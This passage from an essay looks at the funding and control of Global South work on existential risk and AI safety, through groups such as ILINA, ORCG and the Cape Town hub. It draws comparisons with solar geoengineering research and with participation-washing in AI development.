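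Funding is tight. The ILINA Program planned to pay each fellow $12,000 and still needed $79,950, enough for six stipends and some travel, according to *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, its appeal on a donation website. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American charity, receives the donations on its behalf. ILINA was still active in early 2026, when *Junior Research Fellowship* invited applications by 27 February for research on AI policy or technical safety.

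### A Spanish-speaking observatory

Ulloa Ruiz's group, now called the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG), is only partly a Southern organisation. It started in Spain, where, as Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, it ran a pilot and signed an agreement with Madrid's city hall, with plans to expand to Mexico, Colombia and Chile.

Some of ORCG's research examines what one country should do about a global danger. One paper looks at which foods Argentina could produce if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun, and finds that with quick changes the country could avoid famine and still export food to its neighbours. According to ORCG, an official commission on risk scenarios included the group's chapter on extreme food catastrophes in a working manual. The group also surveyed biosafety professionals in nine Latin American countries, who most wanted training and stronger regulation.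 Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico, wrote the prologue to the new edition of the group's main report.

In its early appeals, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales gave priority to food. In one, it planned to use its limited money for work on food supplies during a nuclear winter, and to take up pandemics and AI regulation if donations allowed. By the end of 2024, however, the group (ORCG) had money for AI work through 2025, with support from Longview Philanthropy and Open Philanthropy, while its other work was short of funds. Much of the AI work was about the European Union, including its AI law and supercomputers.

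Funders didn't necessarily dictate this change, since AI had advanced quickly and Spain has to apply European law. But the projects most specific to Latin America were left without money. In April 2025 ORCG made an emergency appeal for several of them, including a biosecurity workshop in Mexico. A year later, *Guillem Bas*, an archive of the group's posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, listed nothing after that appeal. The group may have run out of money or just stopped posting there.

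### Cape Town

South Africa has a newer centre, the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security at the University of Cape Town, which the British and Canadian governments fund. UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* says the hub aims for African perspectives to shape international debates "rather than simply responding to external frameworks". AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* reports that the researcher Chinasa Okolo, speaking at the launch, welcomed the hub as a chance for Africans to define AI safety for themselves.

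A research fellowship in the same city divides control in a similar way. A local group, AI Safety South Africa, ran the programme, while the Cooperative AI Foundation provided "funding and research oversight", according to the foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. In Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, the organisers say they hope to shape Africa's research agenda. They had money for six fellows, at about $20,500 each, and room for nine more.

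Building independent AI safety work in Africa can still require seeking support abroad. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) urges Africans not to wait for solutions imposed by the North. A new centre, described in CAIRN's *Centre for African AI Risk and Governance*, plans to study whether public services in six African countries are ready for AI. It intends to look for its first funders and advisers at an effective altruism conference in New York in October 2026.

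### The lesson of solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting or blocking some sunlight, for example with tiny particles high in the atmosphere. It would affect every country, but *Conducting more inclusive solar geoengineering research* (Kravitz and Sikka, 2021) explains that researchers in rich countries directed most of the early work. Others had few practical ways to join. Participants at meetings argued about what the developing world thought, sometimes as if it had a single opinion.

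Kravitz, a climate scientist, re-examined one of his own studies to show why this matters. He and his colleagues had used 12 climate models to estimate how much dimming would bring temperature and rainfall in 22 regions closest to their earlier levels. In every model, any amount of dimming made the change in rainfall worse in at least one region, but the region differed from model to model. Other researchers cited the study as evidence both that moderate dimming would help everyone and that it would create winners and losers. A farmer in Mali needs to know whether her region is one of the losers, and she can't learn that from a global average.

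The Degrees Initiative, a British charity, pays scientists in the Global South to investigate such questions. Futerman cited it in the debate about pluralism. Without giving figures, he said that its researchers, all in developing countries, now formed the world's largest geoengineering team, and that he believed they cost less than a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

The money has changed some of the questions researchers study. In 2020 Romaric Odoulami and colleagues in Cape Town studied droughts like the one that had nearly emptied the city's reservoirs, and found that dimming sunlight could greatly reduce the risk of another. A 2022 study had authors in Bangladesh, South Africa and the United States, and its first author worked at Georgetown University in Washington. It found that if emissions stayed high, dimming could put a billion more people at risk of malaria than warming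 alone.

Critics worry that Southern scientists' participation makes a Northern project look legitimate. The Nigerian scholar Chukwumerije Okereke objected in 2023 to making Africa a testing ground for sunlight-dimming technology, and African environment ministers called that year for international rules against using it. The malaria study is evidence against the simplest version of this criticism, that funders only want good publicity, because it reported an unfavourable result. But the scientists are funded to study the effects of dimming, not to ask whether another response to climate change deserves the money more. Their work can make dimming seem a normal option even when their findings are unfavourable.

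### Inclusion without control

The same worry exists in AI development. *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* (Chan, Okolo and colleagues, 2021) discusses "participation-washing", in which a project gains moral credit just because certain people took part. The paper argues that companies should share power over AI as well as hire more people from poor countries. Okolo later spoke at the launch in Cape Town and co-wrote the ILINA paper.

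One of their examples is data labelling, in which workers tag images or text so that a system can learn from them. The workers are essential to the product, but the job teaches them few skills and offers no promotion. At one company, Samasource, they earned about $8 a day, while the company made $19 million in 2019. Although $8 a day may be a living wage in some places, it gives the workers no influence over what the company builds.

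Research laboratories are a closer comparison with extinction research. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 62 AI labs run by Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Of these labs, 68% were outside the United States, but 68% of the staff were inside it, and only four labs were in Africa. The companies also tended to bring in directors from elsewhere. Microsoft's director in Nairobi, for example, came from its lab in India. A company can therefore open a lab in a new country while still making most decisions at headquarters.

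This argument doesn't settle who should get the power. A director from Senegal or India may understand conditions in Ghana or Kenya better than one from California, or may just have attended the same universities as the Californian. Abungu has degrees from Nairobi and Harvard, and it would be odd to hold that against him. But if every Southern leader has to study at Harvard or Cambridge first, the field may not get many new ideas from appointing people of more nationalities.

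### What would count as success?

There has been some progress on research questions. The Argentine food study and the 5% threshold are specific enough for others to use and criticise. They would show that the field as a whole has changed only if they affected work elsewhere, for instance if a large AI company adopted a damage threshold that depended on the size of a country's economy.

Authorship is the easiest thing to measure. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* has 25 authors, at least 19 of whom name African institutions. The ILINA paper has nine, most of whom also do. Three people worked on both papers, which suggests that the group is still small. Across the field, the best evidence is that British and American authors account for around 60% of publications, but this figure combines many years of work and doesn't show a trend. Repeating the search with separate figures for papers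 published before and after 2023 could show one, although publishing is slow and even a real change might take several years to appear.

Citations would show whether anyone uses the new work. A fair comparison would match Southern papers with Northern ones of the same age on the same subject, and count citations from outside the authors' own region. Nobody seems to have done this for existential risk research. The ILINA paper is only months old, so a low count today would mean little.

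The field's own members don't claim to have finished widening it. In *From distant catastrophe to present action*, a proposal for a 2026 conference panel, Bland, Sundaram and Avin mention "recent moves to open up" the field. They also repeat the criticism that it relies on narrow ethical assumptions that most of the world doesn't share. All three signed the 2024 principles.

Control of money has probably changed least. ILINA, ORCG and the Cape Town hub all depend heavily on donors in Europe and North America, and neither statement set a target for sharing decisions about grants. Northern institutes depend on the same few donors, but nobody in Nairobi has comparable power to turn down a proposal from Oxford. A large funder could test what that power would change by giving a committee in Kenya or Colombia a fixed sum to award for five years, then comparing the committee's choices with those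 of its own staff. If the two groups chose similar projects, the field's priorities would seem to depend less on where its funders live.
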